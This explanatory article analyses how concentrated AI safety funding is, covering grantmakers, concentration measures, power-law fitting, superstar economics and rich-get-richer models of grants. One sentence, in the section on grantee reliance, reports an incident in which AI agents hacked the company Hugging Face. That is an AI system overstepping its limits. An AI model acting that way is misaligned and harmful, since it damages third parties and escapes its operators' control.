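# Concentration of Funding and Attention in AI Safety and Other Nonprofit Research

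## AI safety funding and the measures of concentration

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether because the systems pursue aims their makers did not intend or because people misuse them. Much of it is technical. Researchers train models to behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, and examine their inner workings to find out how they arrive at an answer. The rest concerns laws, company rules and agreements between countries.

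AI safety funding has grown quickly, and people in the field argue about whether it is too concentrated. Concentration is the degree to which a few funders, organisations, people or topics account for most of a total. Researchers have studied it in public science and charity for decades, using far better records than exist for AI safety.

### Who pays, and how a grant comes about

Philanthropic funders give to nonprofits, universities and individuals. The largest is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest for people who seek or make grants, lists thirteen such funders in its main table as of 1 November 2026. AI companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI employ their own safety researchers. Governments also provide funding. AI Forge, a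 programme of the US defence research agency DARPA and the National Science Foundation, offers university-led teams about $1.5 million each for a year's work. Some funds combine all three sources. The Alignment Project, a fund of over £27 million at the UK government's AI Security Institute, has backers including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and several philanthropies.

A grant can start with an open application, a funder's call for proposals on a set theme, or the funder's own search for people worth backing. Coefficient Giving mostly finds grantees through its own search. A staff member then investigates what the group plans to do, what it would cost, and whether these are the right people to do it. If the findings are favourable, colleagues approve the grant, usually for a fixed term, after which the grantee must seek renewal. The head of Coefficient's AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking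 wrote in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that a typical grant now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the main investigator. In one case, Coefficient took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute.

Unlike a business, a research nonprofit doesn't earn its income from the people it serves, so it doesn't directly lose money when they dislike its work. Epoch AI, for example, publishes data on AI progress for anyone to read, and the money for its current expansion comes from a three-year, $68 million renewal that Coefficient's staff recommended. Nearly everyone stands to gain from safer AI, but published findings are free, so each beneficiary can leave others to pay for them. AI companies buy some of the work, but a group that investigates those companies has good reason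 to seek income elsewhere. The size of an organisation in this field therefore depends mostly on what donors think of it, and only indirectly on what its work is worth to the people who use it.

### Five questions about concentration

To ask whether AI safety is "concentrated" is to ask at least five things at once.

| Question | Units | Total that the units share |
|---|---|---|
| How few funders supply the money? | Funders | Money given in a year |
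| How few organisations receive it? | Grantees | Money received in a year |
| Where do researchers work? | Employers | Researchers |
| Which topics do they study? | Topics | Researchers' time, or papers |
| Who gets public attention? | People and organisations | News coverage, readers |

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In a field with ten research groups and $100 million a year, if a single foundation gave each group $10 million, the supply of money would be as concentrated as possible, but the groups would share it equally. If ten foundations instead each gave $10 million to the same group, the supply would be evenly split among the foundations, but one group would receive all the money.

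Real funders do converge on the same grantee, though less completely. The research nonprofit FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million during 2025, and *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists five principal supporters, among them Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. This funding would count as five separate sources in a measure of funders but as one large recipient in a measure of grantees.

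The concentration of funding does not determine the concentration of topics or attention. Ten groups with equal budgets might all work on the same problem, while one large group might work on several. The smallest group may well include the researcher whom journalists call most often.

### Top share, Gini coefficient and HHI

Research on funding concentration relies mainly on three measures. For a field of n organisations, let xᵢ be the income of organisation i, T the total income, and sᵢ = xᵢ / T the organisation's share.

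The top share is the fraction of the total that the largest few units hold. For the largest k:

Top-k share = s₁ + s₂ + … + sₖ (largest first)

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality. It adds up the income gaps between all pairs of organisations and scales the sum, so that 0 means equal incomes and a value close to 1 means that one unit has everything:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2nT)

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI, is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

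HHI = Σᵢ (100 sᵢ)²

It reaches 10,000 when one unit holds everything. Its lowest value is 10,000/n, when all units are equal.

A hypothetical field has five organisations with yearly incomes of $50 million, $20 million, $15 million, $10 million and $5 million, for a total of $100 million. The top-one share is 50% and the top-two share is 70%. The income gaps between the ten pairs of organisations ($30 million between the first and second, $35 million between the first and third, and so on) add up to $200 million. The Gini formula counts each pair twice, so the coefficient is 400 / (2 × 5 × 100) = 0.40. The HHI is 50² + 20² + 15² + 10² + 5² = 2,500 + 400 + 225 + 100 + 25 = 3,250. Since 10,000 / 3,250 is about 3.1, the field is as concentrated as one with roughly three organisations of equal size.

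The largest organisation accounts for 2,500 of the HHI's 3,250 points because squaring gives great weight to big shares and almost none to small ones. The Gini coefficient counts every organisation as one member of the population, however little money it has, so the two measures can move in opposite directions. For example, if five new groups join the field with $1 million each and nobody else's income changes, the HHI can fall while the Gini coefficient rises.

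| Field | Top-one share | Gini | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five organisations: 50, 20, 15, 10, 5 | 50% | 0.40 | 3,250 |
| The same five, plus five newcomers with 1 each | 48% | 0.64 | 2,952 |
| Three organisations of equal size | 33% | 0.00 | 3,333 |

The newcomers have made the field slightly less concentrated by the HHI, because the leader's share of the money has shrunk a little. They have also made it much more unequal by the Gini coefficient, because half of the organisations now receive very small sums. The last row shows the opposite case, a field with no inequality and the highest HHI of the three.

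AI safety funding includes many tiny grants and a few enormous ones, so its Gini coefficient depends on whether the small grants are counted. According to Manifund, the training organisation BlueDot Impact had made 1,181 "rapid grants" by 1 November 2026, worth about $3.5 million in total, or around $3,000 each. Coefficient approved $160 million for one new organisation, Resolution. Counting each small grant as a separate recipient gives a Gini coefficient near 1. Leaving the small grants out lowers the Gini coefficient but hardly changes the HHI. A Gini coefficient for grants therefore means little unless the reader knows the size below which the analyst excluded them.

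The share held by the top ten can only be compared between fields of similar size, because ten charities are a tiny minority of 4,000 but half of 20. The share held by the top 1% avoids this problem but has no sensible meaning in a field of five.

### Persistence, and reliance on one source

The top share, the Gini coefficient and the HHI each describe concentration at a single date. If the largest and smallest of the five invented organisations traded places next year, all three measures would stay the same. They therefore don't measure persistence, meaning whether the same units stay on top. Measuring persistence requires following names over time, for instance by calculating what fraction of this year's ten largest grantees were among the ten largest five years ago. A newcomer's prospects are very different in a field where the big grants rotate than in one where the same names win every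 year.

Coefficient is the largest AI safety funder in Manifund's figures for 2025 and, by a wide margin, in its estimates for 2026. Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises wealthy donors on their giving, is second in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation, which gave nothing to AI safety that year, is second in the 2026 estimates.

Reliance is measured for a single grantee, most simply as the share of its income that comes from its largest source. If five funders each give $20 million to a different organisation, the HHI is 2,000 for both funders and grantees, the lowest value possible with five of each. Each organisation would still lose all its income if its only funder stopped giving.

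The chief scientist of Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory, helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reported that the laboratory runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, which put its own recently recommended support at more than $70 million over two years. Redwood therefore probably relies heavily on Coefficient, but measuring how heavily would also require Redwood's total income.

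Nonprofit finance researchers also often compute an HHI for a single grantee's income, but they usually group the income by type, such as donations, fees and investment returns, rather than by donor. By this measure, a charity funded entirely by one billionaire's donations and a charity funded entirely by ten thousand small donations both score 10,000.

### What counts as a funder, and what counts as AI safety

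Measures of concentration depend on whether they count grantmakers or donors. Manifund's table lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund separately, but Moskovitz, the donor behind Coefficient Giving, supplies $29 million of the fund's 2026 main round, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, supplies $34 million. Counting grantmakers here makes funding look less concentrated than counting donors would. It can also make funding look more concentrated, because one grantmaker may direct money from several donors. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reported that the organisation directed more than $200 million that year, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz.

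Even separate donors may not be independent. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of both Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on AI. If so, a fall in the value of AI companies would shrink both fortunes at once, and an HHI computed from their giving would not reflect that risk.

The total is harder still to estimate, even for philanthropy alone. Some money appears twice, as when Coefficient makes a grant to BlueDot and BlueDot passes part of it on. Estimates also change. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* put Longview's 2026 giving at $350 million, and the November version puts it at $200 million.

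Including company and government spending changes measured concentration far more. Suppose one philanthropic funder gives $50 million a year and five others give $10 million each. The largest provides half of the total, and the HHI is 3,000. If the total also includes two AI companies that spend $60 million and $40 million on their own safety teams, and a government agency that spends $50 million, the largest philanthropic funder's share drops to 20%, the HHI drops to 1,712, and the largest spender is a company, even though no one's spending has changed. This is the denominator problem, in which measured concentration depends on which spending is counted in the total.

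Manifund's table leaves out company teams. It also leaves out AI Forge and a commitment by the chip maker NVIDIA of computing power "valued at $250 million" over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. To put the companies back in, one would need to know what they spend, and the available figures are substitutes for that:

- Computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that AI companies publish how they allocate it. Safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's own research and development compute in the week of 13–20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). That is one week, by the company's own estimate, and it does not include salaries.
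- Staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, an opinion column, made a rough estimate that the people working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight.
- Publications. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* takes the share of companies' research output that deals with safety, with a warning at the top that the link between this number and the thing of interest is doubtful.

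These measures need not agree, since a small team can use a great deal of computing power. It is also unclear what counts as safety work. OpenAI's new safety monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). This could be counted as research or as a running cost, like a factory's fire alarms. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for public disclosure of how companies use their chips, lists monitoring separately from research and development in its example, and needs a supplement to explain which research counts as work on capabilities.

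Such choices matter because the companies are so large. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). One per cent of that is $168 million, the same amount that Coefficient committed to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in all of 2024. Misjudging the share of revenue that one company spends on safety by one percentage point, for one quarter, can therefore produce an error as large as a year of giving by the field's largest philanthropic funder. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026, but the companies have also grown since 2024.

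EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) found no figures specifically on funding for independent researchers in China, which is a further gap in the data. Most of the research groups there are at universities. The research organisation Concordia AI counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025.

The right total depends on the purpose. The narrow total of philanthropic grants is close to right for judging a nonprofit's funding prospects, because a nonprofit cannot apply for a company's internal budget and can lead an AI Forge project only if it is an American university. A study of who decides what safety research gets done has to include the company teams, even though the best available figure for them is a guess.

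## Power laws and winner-take-all markets

"Heavy-tailed", "power law" and "winner-take-all" mean different things, though people who discuss lopsided funding often use them interchangeably. In a heavy-tailed distribution, very large values are common enough to make up much of the total. A power law is a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of exceeding a size x is proportional to x raised to a fixed negative power. Both terms describe how sizes are distributed, whereas "winner-take-all" describes how a market sets rewards. In such a market, reward depends on rank, so small differences in performance bring large differences in reward. A list of grants cannot confirm that this is the cause of lopsided funding, because it records the rewards but not the performance.

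Any of the three can be true without the others. Suppose a foundation ranks a hundred applicants and gives $1.5 million to each of the top ten. Funding depends only on rank, and the eleventh applicant may get nothing despite being almost as good as the tenth, but the ten grants are equal, so they have no heavy tail. Another foundation pays laboratories $100 for each blood sample they analyse. If a few laboratories analyse vastly more samples than the rest, its grants will be heavy-tailed, even though rank doesn't affect what any laboratory receives.

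### The Pareto share formula

City sizes have a heavy tail. *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (Clauset, Shalizi and Newman, 2007) gives the average population of an American city, town or village in 2000 as 8,226, while New York had about eight million people. Adult heights have no such tail, since hardly anyone is twice as tall as the average.

The simplest power law is the Pareto distribution, which takes its name from Vilfredo Pareto, who studied the distribution of wealth at the end of the nineteenth century. It has a minimum size m and a tail exponent a:

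P(X > x) = (m / x)^a, for x at or above m

The tail is heavier when a is smaller. With a = 2, grants above $2 million are a quarter as common as those above $1 million, and grants above $20 million are a quarter as common as those above $10 million. With a = 1, each doubling of the threshold only halves the number of grants above it.

The share of the total that the largest fraction p holds follows in three steps.

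1. The smallest member of the top fraction has size m × p^(−1/a), which comes from setting the formula above equal to p and solving for x.
2. The mean of a Pareto distribution is a / (a − 1) times its minimum, provided that a is greater than 1. The top fraction is itself a Pareto distribution with a higher minimum, so its mean is larger than the overall mean by a factor of p^(−1/a).
3. The top fraction's share of the total is its share of the members, p, times that factor:

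Top share = p × p^(−1/a) = p^(1 − 1/a)

In a Pareto distribution with exponent a, the top fraction p holds a share p^(1 − 1/a) of the total. When a = 1.16, the top 20% hold 80% of the total, which is the "80/20 rule", and the top 1% hold 53%. When a = 2, the top 20% hold 45% and the top 1% hold 10%. The Gini coefficient is 1 / (2a − 1), which gives 0.76 in the first case and 0.33 in the second.

Published exponents are easy to misread because many researchers report the exponent of the distribution's density, usually written α, instead of the tail exponent a, which describes the chance of exceeding a size. α equals a + 1. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which derives the share formula using α, lists an α of 2.30 for American cities. The tail exponent is therefore 1.30, which puts about 60% of the population in the largest 10% of cities.

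When a is 1 or less, the mean is infinite and the formula no longer applies. Any real list of grants still has an average, but it depends mostly on the largest grant, and the top 1%'s share approaches 100% as the list grows. Even when a is slightly above 1, a few hundred grants will usually look less concentrated than the formula implies, because the formula includes very large grants so rare that a short list will probably contain none.

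### Telling a power law from a lognormal

An 80/20 split doesn't show that sizes follow a power law. The usual alternative is the lognormal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm follows the normal bell curve. Lognormals tend to arise when many independent factors multiply. A lognormal with a standard deviation of 1.68 on the logarithmic scale also gives the top 20% a share of 80%, but it differs greatly from the power law within that top 20%.

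| Distribution | Top 20% | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1.16 | 80% | 53% | 39% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 45% | 10% | 3% |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.68 | 80% | 26% | 8% |

Analysts traditionally test for a power law by plotting the sizes on logarithmic axes and looking for a straight line, because taking logarithms of the Pareto formula gives a line with slope −a. But other distributions also look straight over a limited range. When Clauset and colleagues plotted samples of 100 from a power law, a lognormal and an exponential distribution, all three plots were roughly straight, even though the exponential isn't heavy-tailed.

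Fitting the line by ordinary regression adds a further error. The same researchers generated 10,000 values from a power law with a tail exponent of 1.5 and fitted lines to histograms of them. The estimates ranged from about 0.2 to 0.5, low enough to imply an infinite mean, and the calculated margins of error did not reveal the mistake. Lines fitted to the cumulative curve, which plots the fraction of values above each size, gave much better estimates. A high r², the usual measure of how well a line fits, does not establish that data follow a power law, because data from other distributions can also produce one.

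Their own procedure has three stages. The analyst begins by estimating where the power law starts, since few real quantities follow one over their whole range. For each candidate threshold m, the analyst fits an exponent to the n values above it:

a = n / Σᵢ ln(xᵢ / m)

The best threshold is the one that leaves the smallest gap between the fitted curve and the data. Next, the analyst generates many artificial data sets from the fitted power law and fits each in the same way. If 10% or fewer lie further from their own fitted curves than the real data do from theirs, the power law is an implausible description. Finally, the analyst compares how probable the data are under the power law and under each alternative distribution, and checks whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is not, there are too few data to choose between them.

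Often neither a power law nor a lognormal fits the data clearly better. Clauset and colleagues applied the procedure to 24 data sets that others had thought followed power laws. Seventeen were compatible with a power law, but only the word frequencies in *Moby-Dick* gave convincing evidence for one. They could rule out the lognormal for just one of the 24, the sizes of files sent over the web. The two distributions fitted about equally well even for citations to scientific papers, a set of 415,229 papers with 3,455 above the threshold of 160 citations.

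A few hundred grants are therefore unlikely to show whether grant sizes follow a power law. With samples of 100 or fewer, the procedure could not reject a power law even when the data came from another distribution, and estimating the threshold reliably took about 1,000 values above it. If a funder has made 300 grants, 50 of them above the threshold, and the fitted exponent is 1.16, the standard error is roughly the exponent divided by the square root of 50, or 0.16. One standard error either way gives a range from 1.00 to 1.32, so the 50 grants could come from a distribution in which the largest fifth of grants account for nearly all the money, or one in which they account for 68%.

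Researchers can sometimes rule out a power law with only a short list of values. *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law* illustrated the share formula with the fortunes of the richest Americans in 2003. The exponent it used implies that the richest fifth hold 86% of the wealth. Clauset and colleagues later tested those 400 fortunes and rejected the power law, although none of the alternatives they tried fitted better. Grant sizes should depart from a pure power law at the top, because no funder can give more than it has.

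The exact shape of the distribution doesn't matter for many purposes, such as calculating the top share from a complete list of grants. It does matter for predicting grants larger than any yet made, as the last column of the table suggests, and for inferring causes. Certain growth processes generate power laws, including some in which organisations that already have money attract more of it, but if a lognormal fits the sizes equally well, they are weak evidence for any of these processes.

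### Rosen's model of superstars

In "The Economics of Superstars" (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people in some occupations earn enormous sums and dominate their fields. His explanation rests on two conditions and doesn't require these people to be enormously more talented than everyone else.

Two conditions help create winner-take-all markets. The first is that buyers do not accept several lesser performers in place of a better one. Two mediocre surgeries are no substitute for one good one, and a listener who spends an evening on a dull singer cannot spend it on a better one. The second, which economists call joint consumption, is that one performer can serve many buyers at little extra cost. A singer makes about the same effort for a thousand listeners as for ten, and a recording can reach millions.

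A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two conditions combine. Suppose an evening out takes $10 worth of each listener's time and trouble, and listeners value a performance at $2 for each point of quality. They will pay up to $10 for a singer of quality 10 (2 × 10 − 10) and up to $12 for a singer of quality 11. The second singer is 10% better but can charge 20% more, because the time and trouble are the same for both. Suppose also that the cost of serving one more listener starts at zero and rises by $1 for every thousand listeners. Each singer expands the audience until that cost equals the ticket price, so the first sells 10,000 tickets for $100,000 and the second sells 12,000 for $144,000. The second singer earns 44% more revenue by selling more tickets at a higher price.

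The effect grows as extra listeners become cheaper to serve. It shrinks when a larger audience makes the performance worse, as when a string quartet plays in a stadium. Incomes can be very unequal even if talent is not heavy-tailed, so a few very large incomes are not evidence that a few people are far more talented than everyone else.

Pay for Rosen's performers depends on their quality and rises steeply with it. In the example, the better singer would earn $144,000 whether she ranked first or fifth. In *Winner-Take-All Markets*, the economists Robert Frank and Philip Cook (2013) built on Rosen's work to describe markets in which pay depends more on a person's rank than on how much they produce. In an encyclopedia entry, *Winner-Take-All Society*, they contrast such markets with piecework, where a worker who assembles 101 widgets in a week earns 1% more than one who assembles 100.

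Valuable performers earn high pay only when buyers compete for them. Frank made this point about chief executives in an essay for The American Prospect. Those at America's 200 largest companies earned on average 150 times as much as a production worker in 1990. A Japanese chief executive earned 16 times as much as an average worker and a German one 21 times, although Frank thought them just as valuable. Japanese and German companies seldom tried to hire each other's executives, so competing offers rarely drove up their salaries.

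### Contests that attract too many entrants

Frank and Cook also argued that large prizes draw too many people into a contest. When one more actor tries to become a film star, the public gains only if she is better than everyone already trying, which becomes less likely as more people enter. In Frank's comparison, the fastest runner in a school of 1,001 pupils is barely faster, on average, than the fastest in a school of 1,000. But the newcomer considers her own chance of winning, most of which comes at the expense of other entrants. She ignores their loss just as a polluter ignores the people downwind. The public also loses whatever she would have produced in another job.

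*Excess entry in an experimental winner-take-all market* (Fischbacher and Thöni, 2007) tested the argument in a laboratory. In each of ten rounds, every member of a group decided whether to enter a contest or stay out, without knowing the others' choices. Staying out was worth 45 points on average. One entrant, drawn at random, won a prize that grew with the number of entrants, and the other entrants got nothing.

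| Entrants | Prize | Prize added by the last entrant | Average winnings per entrant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 130 | 30 | 65 |
| 3 | 155 | 25 | 51.7 |
| 4 | 175 | 20 | 43.8 |
| 5 | 190 | 15 | 38 |

The group earns the most with one entrant, because a second adds 30 points to the prize but gives up the 45 they could earn outside. The second and third entrants still do better by entering, since the second can expect 65 points and the third 51.7. A fourth would do better outside. In a group of seven, total earnings fall from 370 points with one entrant to 335 with three, so self-interest alone lowers the group's earnings by 35 points, even if everyone calculates perfectly.

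For groups of any size, the theory predicts an average of 3 to 3.8 entrants, depending on how players randomise their choices, but Fischbacher and Thöni observed 4.11 in groups of seven and 5.32 in groups of eleven. Players' guesses about how many others would enter were right on average, so they had not simply underestimated the competition. A later paper, *Explaining Excess Entry in Winner-Take-All Markets*, reported experiments whose results fitted the explanation that people give too much weight to a small chance of a large prize. It found no support for the idea that people enter because they enjoy winning or imagine that they control the outcome.

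Frank and Cook's argument applies only partly to research, because a research group that ranks twentieth can still publish something useful, while the losers in the experiment produced nothing. The waste is greatest when many groups race for the same result, especially since the first group to reach it gets most of the credit, and when applicants spend months on proposals that nobody funds. But research also benefits people who never pay for it, so too few people may enter the field to begin with. The argument alone therefore cannot show that AI safety, or any other research field, has too many entrants.

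### Do research nonprofits fit the superstar model?

Research findings meet the condition of joint consumption better than any singer's performances do. Once a group has published a paper, it can reach ten thousand more readers at almost no extra cost. Readers have limited time and little reason to choose the second-best survey of a subject when the best is also free. Rosen's model therefore explains well why public attention might concentrate on a few groups, if readers can tell whose work is better.

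Money works differently because donors, not readers, pay for the research. A large audience leads to a large budget only if donors choose to reward it. A singer earns the ticket price times the audience, but Epoch AI depends on donors, so ten times as many readers would not directly bring it more revenue. A donor might pay generously for a report that six legislators read and nothing for one that a million people read.

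A research group that receives twice as much money has to do more research, whereas a singer can reach more listeners with the same performance. The group must find more good projects and hire and supervise more people, and at some point each further dollar achieves less. The faster this happens, the less extra money a small advantage in quality justifies. Suppose a group of quality q with budget B produces work of value q × B^b, where b lies between 0 and 1. A donor who wants the most value from a fixed sum will set budgets in proportion to q^(1/(1 − b)). If b is 0.5, doubling a budget raises the value of the work by 41%, and a group that is 10% better than another should get 21% more money. If b is 0.9, doubling the budget raises the value by 87%, and the better group should get 2.6 times as much money as the other. The better group's share approaches 100% as b approaches 1.

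Reward can thus rise faster than quality among nonprofits too, but how much faster depends on a group's capacity to grow, which probably varies a good deal. Buying more computing power is easier than hiring more experienced supervisors. When Coefficient Giving approved its grant to the new organisation Resolution, its staff evidently believed that some groups could use very large sums from the start, but that belief doesn't show how much the last million will achieve.

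Whether several weaker groups can replace a better one depends on the work. Ten competent mathematicians may not be able to prove a hard theorem that one exceptional mathematician can, and Coefficient's grant for Jacob Tsimerman's institute seems to pay for a particular person's abilities. For replications, training courses and policy work in different countries, several decent efforts can be worth more than a single excellent one. BlueDot Impact's tiny grants make sense only if small contributions add up. Donors can also divide their money among many groups, whereas a listener choosing between performers has only one evening to fill.

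Buyers in Rosen's model know how good the performers are, but donors often don't know how good a research group is, because it can take years to learn whether a line of work was worth pursuing and nonprofits have no sales figures. Suppose that one group is 10% better than another and that a reviewer's estimate of each is typically wrong by 20% in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the reviewer will rate the weaker group higher about 36% of the time. This uncertainty doesn't necessarily spread money more evenly. Frank pointed out that companies pay enormous salaries to chief executives whose ability they can't be sure of, because the companies have similar expectations about who is best. If donors also have similar expectations, funding may be as concentrated as in Rosen's model but less closely tied to quality.

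Donors also don't bid against one another as Frank's companies do. A grant usually covers the cost of a plan, so a donor who thinks a group's work is worth $50 million will still offer $5 million if that is what the work costs. If a second donor joins, the first is more likely to pay less than to pay more. A superstar's income, by contrast, is mostly payment above cost. Nonprofits do have to bid for individual researchers, whom AI companies also want to hire. A company can build one person's idea into a product that millions of people use, which satisfies Rosen's conditions almost perfectly, and a nonprofit that wants to keep that person has to come close to the company's offer.

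The superstar model therefore fits readers' attention and researchers' pay well. It fits organisations' budgets only where weaker groups can't do the same work, the better group can grow without losing much quality, and donors can tell which group is better. Where donors can't tell, a large grant shows whom they trust, and that trust needs a separate explanation.

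## Cumulative advantage in research grants

Donors who cannot judge a group's work directly may look at whether others have funded it before. If they do, a first grant won partly by luck makes a second one more likely. This is an example of cumulative advantage, in which earlier success itself raises the chance of later success, even when merit is equal. The sociologist Robert Merton named it the Matthew effect.

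In *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), Merton drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. The laureates said that famous scientists get too much of the credit for joint papers and for discoveries that several people made independently. Merton thought their testimony carried weight because they were describing a bias that benefited them. He named the effect after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." He also retold how a committee rejected a paper by the physicist Lord Rayleigh when his name was missing from the manuscript, then found merit in it after learning who had written it.

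Merton's effect concerns credit, and he thought it had some use because no chemist could read more than a small fraction of the chemistry literature, and a well-known name helped readers find work that was probably important. He extended the idea to money only near the end of his paper. Universities that had already shown excellence received far more research money and attracted the most promising students. Six American universities trained 22% of the country's new PhDs in the physical and biological sciences, but 69% of those who later won Nobel Prizes.

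Another explanation for those percentages is that the six universities picked the best students to begin with. Likewise, perhaps some researchers keep winning grants because they are better researchers.

This rival explanation, that applicants differ in strength from the start, can produce the same pattern as cumulative advantage. Suppose that half of a hundred applicants are strong, with a 40% chance of winning any grant they apply for, and half are weak, with a 10% chance. The first round produces 25 winners, 20 of them strong. In the second round, 34% of the earlier winners succeed, compared with 22% of the earlier losers. The earlier winners do better only because a larger share of them are strong. When a research group grows from a small first grant to much larger ones, as the AI safety nonprofit Timaeus did, its history fits either explanation.

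### The urn model

Mathematicians study cumulative advantage with an urn of coloured balls. In George Pólya's original version, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. If colours stand for organisations and balls for grants of equal size, each organisation's chance of getting the next grant equals its share of the grants so far.

Suppose two organisations start with one grant each, and each one's chance of winning the next grant equals its share of the grants so far. Whichever wins the third grant then has a two-thirds chance of winning the fourth. The shares swing widely at first and then settle, because each new grant is a smaller part of the total. Every final split is equally likely, so in half of all runs the leading organisation ends up with at least three-quarters of the money, even though the two are equal in merit. If each starts with ten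 grants instead of one, the final shares usually lie within about 11 percentage points of an even split, because each early grant changes the shares less.

Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analysed a more general urn. An organisation that already has k grants attracts the next one with a strength of

F = α × k^β

where α is its merit and β sets how strongly past grants count. Its chance of getting the next grant is its own F divided by the sum of everyone's. The outcome depends above all on whether β is below, at or above 1.

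| β | Chance that an organisation with ten grants beats a rival with five to the next one | Shares in the long run, at equal merit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | Equal |
| 1 | 67% | Unequal, and fixed largely by early luck |
| 2 | 80% | One organisation has nearly everything |

When β is above 1, a single organisation eventually wins every new grant. Nobody can predict which one at the start unless the field is already large and one organisation has a clear lead.

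These results change when organisations differ in merit. At β = 1, the organisation with the highest merit ends up with nearly all the money, however small its advantage. Above 1, a weaker organisation with a head start can keep its lead permanently. Below 1, shares settle in proportion to α^(1/(1 − β)), which has the same form as the budgets a donor would set to get the most value from a fixed sum. The same split could also come from many donors who favour past winners without weighing anything, so the final shares alone are not enough to distinguish the two cases.

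Even if shares would become equal in the long run, the inequality can outlast everyone who works in the field. When reinforcement is slightly weaker than proportional (β = 0.9) and merit is equal, the number of grants has to grow a thousandfold before a gap in shares falls by half. A field that has made 100 grants would need to reach a total of 100,000.

### Simon's growth model

The urn model has a fixed set of organisations, whereas real fields gain new ones. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon published a model with newcomers, which he used to explain, among other things, why a few words make up so much of any book. In the grant version, each new grant goes to a new organisation with probability ρ. Otherwise it goes to an existing organisation, with a chance proportional to the number of grants that organisation already has.

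The model produces a power law, which *Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (Dodds, Dewhurst et al., 2016) derives roughly as follows.

1. After t grants, an organisation that holds S of them has a chance of (1 − ρ) × S / t of getting the next.
2. An organisation that arrived at time t₀ therefore grows, on average, in proportion to (t / t₀)^(1 − ρ).
3. The nth organisation arrives at about time n / ρ, so its size is proportional to n^−(1 − ρ).
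4. Turned around, the number of organisations larger than x is proportional to x^−1/(1 − ρ).

The tail exponent is therefore a = 1 / (1 − ρ), and by the Pareto share formula the top fraction p of organisations holds a share p^ρ of the money. If one grant in ten goes to a newcomer (ρ = 0.1), a is 1.11, the top 20% of organisations hold 85% of the money and the top 1% hold 63%. If half of all grants go to newcomers (ρ = 0.5), a is 2 and the top 20% hold 45%. The formula treats the whole distribution as a power law, which in Simon's model holds only for the larger sizes. In this model, the share of grants that goes to newcomers determines how unequal the field becomes, and merit plays no part.

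Dodds and colleagues also found that the first organisation grows larger than the power law predicts, which Simon had missed. It grows larger by a factor of about 1/ρ, or tenfold if one grant in ten goes to a newcomer. Arrival order matters much less for later organisations. From about the tenth arrival on, an organisation's final rank can vary a hundredfold between runs. Roughly half of all organisations never receive a second grant, and a newcomer that starts with two grants instead of one has far better prospects. Real funders can bypass the mechanism by giving a newcomer a larger start. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution put a new organisation near the top of the field at once, which cannot happen in Simon's model.

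Two later versions of the model are better known than Simon's. Derek de Solla Price used it in 1976 to explain why a few scientific papers collect so many citations, and *Re-inventing Willis* recounts that the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert rediscovered it in 1999. In their paper *Emergence of Scaling in Random Networks*, each newcomer to a network links to a fixed number of existing members, chosen in proportion to the links they already have, a rule they called preferential attachment. Their model gives a tail exponent of 2. When they removed either the newcomers or the preference for well-connected members, the model no longer produced a lasting power law.

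Dodds and colleagues tested the first-mover prediction on the literature that Barabási and Albert's paper on scale-free networks started. They collected 692 papers with "scale-free networks" in the title, fitted a line to the citation counts of all the later papers, and found that the founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the line implied. That ratio gives a ρ of about 0.10, and the slope of the line gave a separate estimate of 0.11. The two estimates agree closely, but they come from one small field chosen because it had an obvious founder, and the founding paper may also have deserved its citations.

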